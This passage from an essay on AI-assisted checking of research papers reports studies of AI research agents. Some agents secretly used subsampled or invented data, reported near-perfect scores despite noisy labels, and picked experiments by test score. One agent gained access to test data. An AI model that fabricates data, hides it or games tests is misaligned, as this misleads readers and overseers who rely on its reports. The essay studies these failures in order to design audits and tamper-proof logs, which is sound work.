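A paper's code still needs to be run, even when an AI judge gives the paper high marks. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that two AI judges gave papers by AI agents an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for comparable papers by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work.

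#### When the finished paper hides what happened

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from idea to paper. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that sorted sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject". The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%.

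The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It had used a smaller sample of the data or made up new data, and sometimes left this out of its papers. Agent Laboratory also used a smaller sample or made up data in two runs, and didn't disclose it in either paper. The reason recorded in the logs for one of those runs was faster training or prototyping.

The researchers also examined how each system chose which experiment to report. They swapped the test scores of five experiments so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score is much like running 20 regressions and publishing the one with the smallest p-value.

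Press reports describe these findings in stronger terms. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that the agents had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and had reported only the best of several runs. The paper shows only that the systems used substitute data without disclosing it, and that their selection process favours good test scores. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering measures, but the finished papers would still have misled readers.

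Both systems predate the current agents and were built to produce research rather than check it, but a checking agent could take the same shortcut. If it ran the training regression on 400 workers to save time, its report could look the same as one based on all 4,000, though a single line in the log would show the difference.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They gave an AI auditor 200 research projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half with the flaw and half without:

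| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped a great deal, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, the auditor would flag about 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones out of every 1,000, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. Someone would have to check each warning before acting on it.

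The researchers added the rarer flaws by hand and changed the logs to match, so the evidence was always there to find. But an agent that writes its own log might leave out a failed run. The program that operates the agent should therefore record every command and result automatically, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the record.

#### Helping people to use the record

Few people will read thousands of lines of logs. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every step, and an "audit agent" that answers questions about the record and can rerun parts of the work. They inserted errors and asked people to find them. People with the audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code.

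A proportion can't exceed 100%, so the figure for people with only the paper and code can't have been above about 11%. The test doesn't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the fuller record, and the researchers were testing their own system. Still, the result suggests that giving a reviewer the code isn't enough if she has no practical way to ask questions about it.

Saving the work at each step also makes errors easier to correct. The audit agents found that a research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues identified the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier saved version, blocked the access and repeated only the affected work.

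### Decide what a sensitivity means

A completed check might show that a result depends on one choice, but a person has to decide what follows from that. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed about four of the ten papers, although every paper had passed code review in both assessments. More code review wouldn't have settled these disagreements, because the code did what each model intended.

The specialist should write down her decision and the reason for it. For the training study, she might accept that the economists wanted to describe the average town, and decide that the abstract should say so. She might also reject their unclustered standard errors, because whole towns received the programme. The authors can then dispute a specific reason, which they couldn't do if the report gave only a summary such as "40% of specifications support the claim".

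Gao and Xiao suggest that journals give referees a short list of the choices that change the conclusion, without an automatic recommendation to accept or reject. The submitting authors could then explain why an alternative doesn't suit their setting, or accept that their conclusion depends on the choice.

### Let the authors reply, and sign the report

The authors may know why something that looks like an error is correct. In the training study, for example, the two "mislabelled" towns may have withdrawn from the programme after the economists wrote the appendix. The code would then be right and the appendix wrong, but no agent could learn this from the files.

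Authors can also confirm that an error in their work is real. In *From Prose to Properties*, agents reported errors in published work. The authors confirmed two of these errors, and the findings received no other human review.

Gao and Xiao argue that authors should be able to inspect an assessment, point out mistakes and answer disputed judgements before anyone publicly identifies their paper. But keeping the ten papers anonymous means outsiders can't check the assessments against them.

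The message to the authors should include the line of code, the corrected output and the conclusion the report draws from it, so that they can check each point themselves. It should also ask about choices the paper doesn't explain, because the authors may have had good reasons they didn't write down. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao found that authors had written nothing about 42% of the choices that agents rated most threatening to the papers' claims.

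Even after mediation, the Institute for Replication's checkers and the original authors disagreed about something in 23% of articles. When a disagreement remains, the journal should publish the authors' reply next to the checkers' report, so that readers can see what is in dispute. If the authors don't answer by a reasonable deadline, the report should say that they had the chance to reply.

The report also needs a named person who takes responsibility for it. Readers of the anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman's work couldn't question anyone or check a full record. Before signing, that person should trace the main numbers to the output, read every error that the agents left unresolved, read the authors' reply, and make sure the wording doesn't go beyond the evidence. A result that changes with the choice of analysis isn't proof of misconduct, and Gao and Xiao warn against inferring intent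 from it.

### Does this cost too much?

An editor might object that ten steps and half a dozen agents are far too much for an ordinary paper. The agents' computing is cheap, with a median cost of $56 per paper in the ten-paper study, but most of the total cost is likely to be people's time.

Suppose the editor and the specialist together spend two days on each paper, a guess that includes writing to the authors. At the $300 a day assumed earlier, their time costs $600, and the whole check costs about $656. That is much less than the $3,900 estimated earlier for one researcher's 13 days, and somewhat less than the American Economic Association's $750 per article. But a journal with 200 papers a year would pay about $131,000, and few journals can spare that much.

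Several of the safeguards need almost no extra resources, because they change the order of the work or who can see what. Choosing the checks before running them takes no more computing than choosing them afterwards. Automatic logs need only storage. Code review adds some work, but not much. The finance study needed 535 rounds for 324 papers, fewer than two per paper.

A harder objection is that more agents may not give better answers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a test in which teams of agents did worse than their best member. The agents here have separate roles and don't have to agree on a joint answer, and the reviewer's task is to find fault with a file. But separate roles could still add delay and false confidence. A journal could test this by planting errors in some packages, then checking half of them with the full arrangement and the rest with a single agent followed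 by a human reader.

Until someone has done that test, journals can start with only a blind rerun, a comparison by script and a saved log for most papers, and keep the specialist's time for mismatches and high-stakes papers. But a journal that plans to publish a criticism should not skip the authors' reply to save money.
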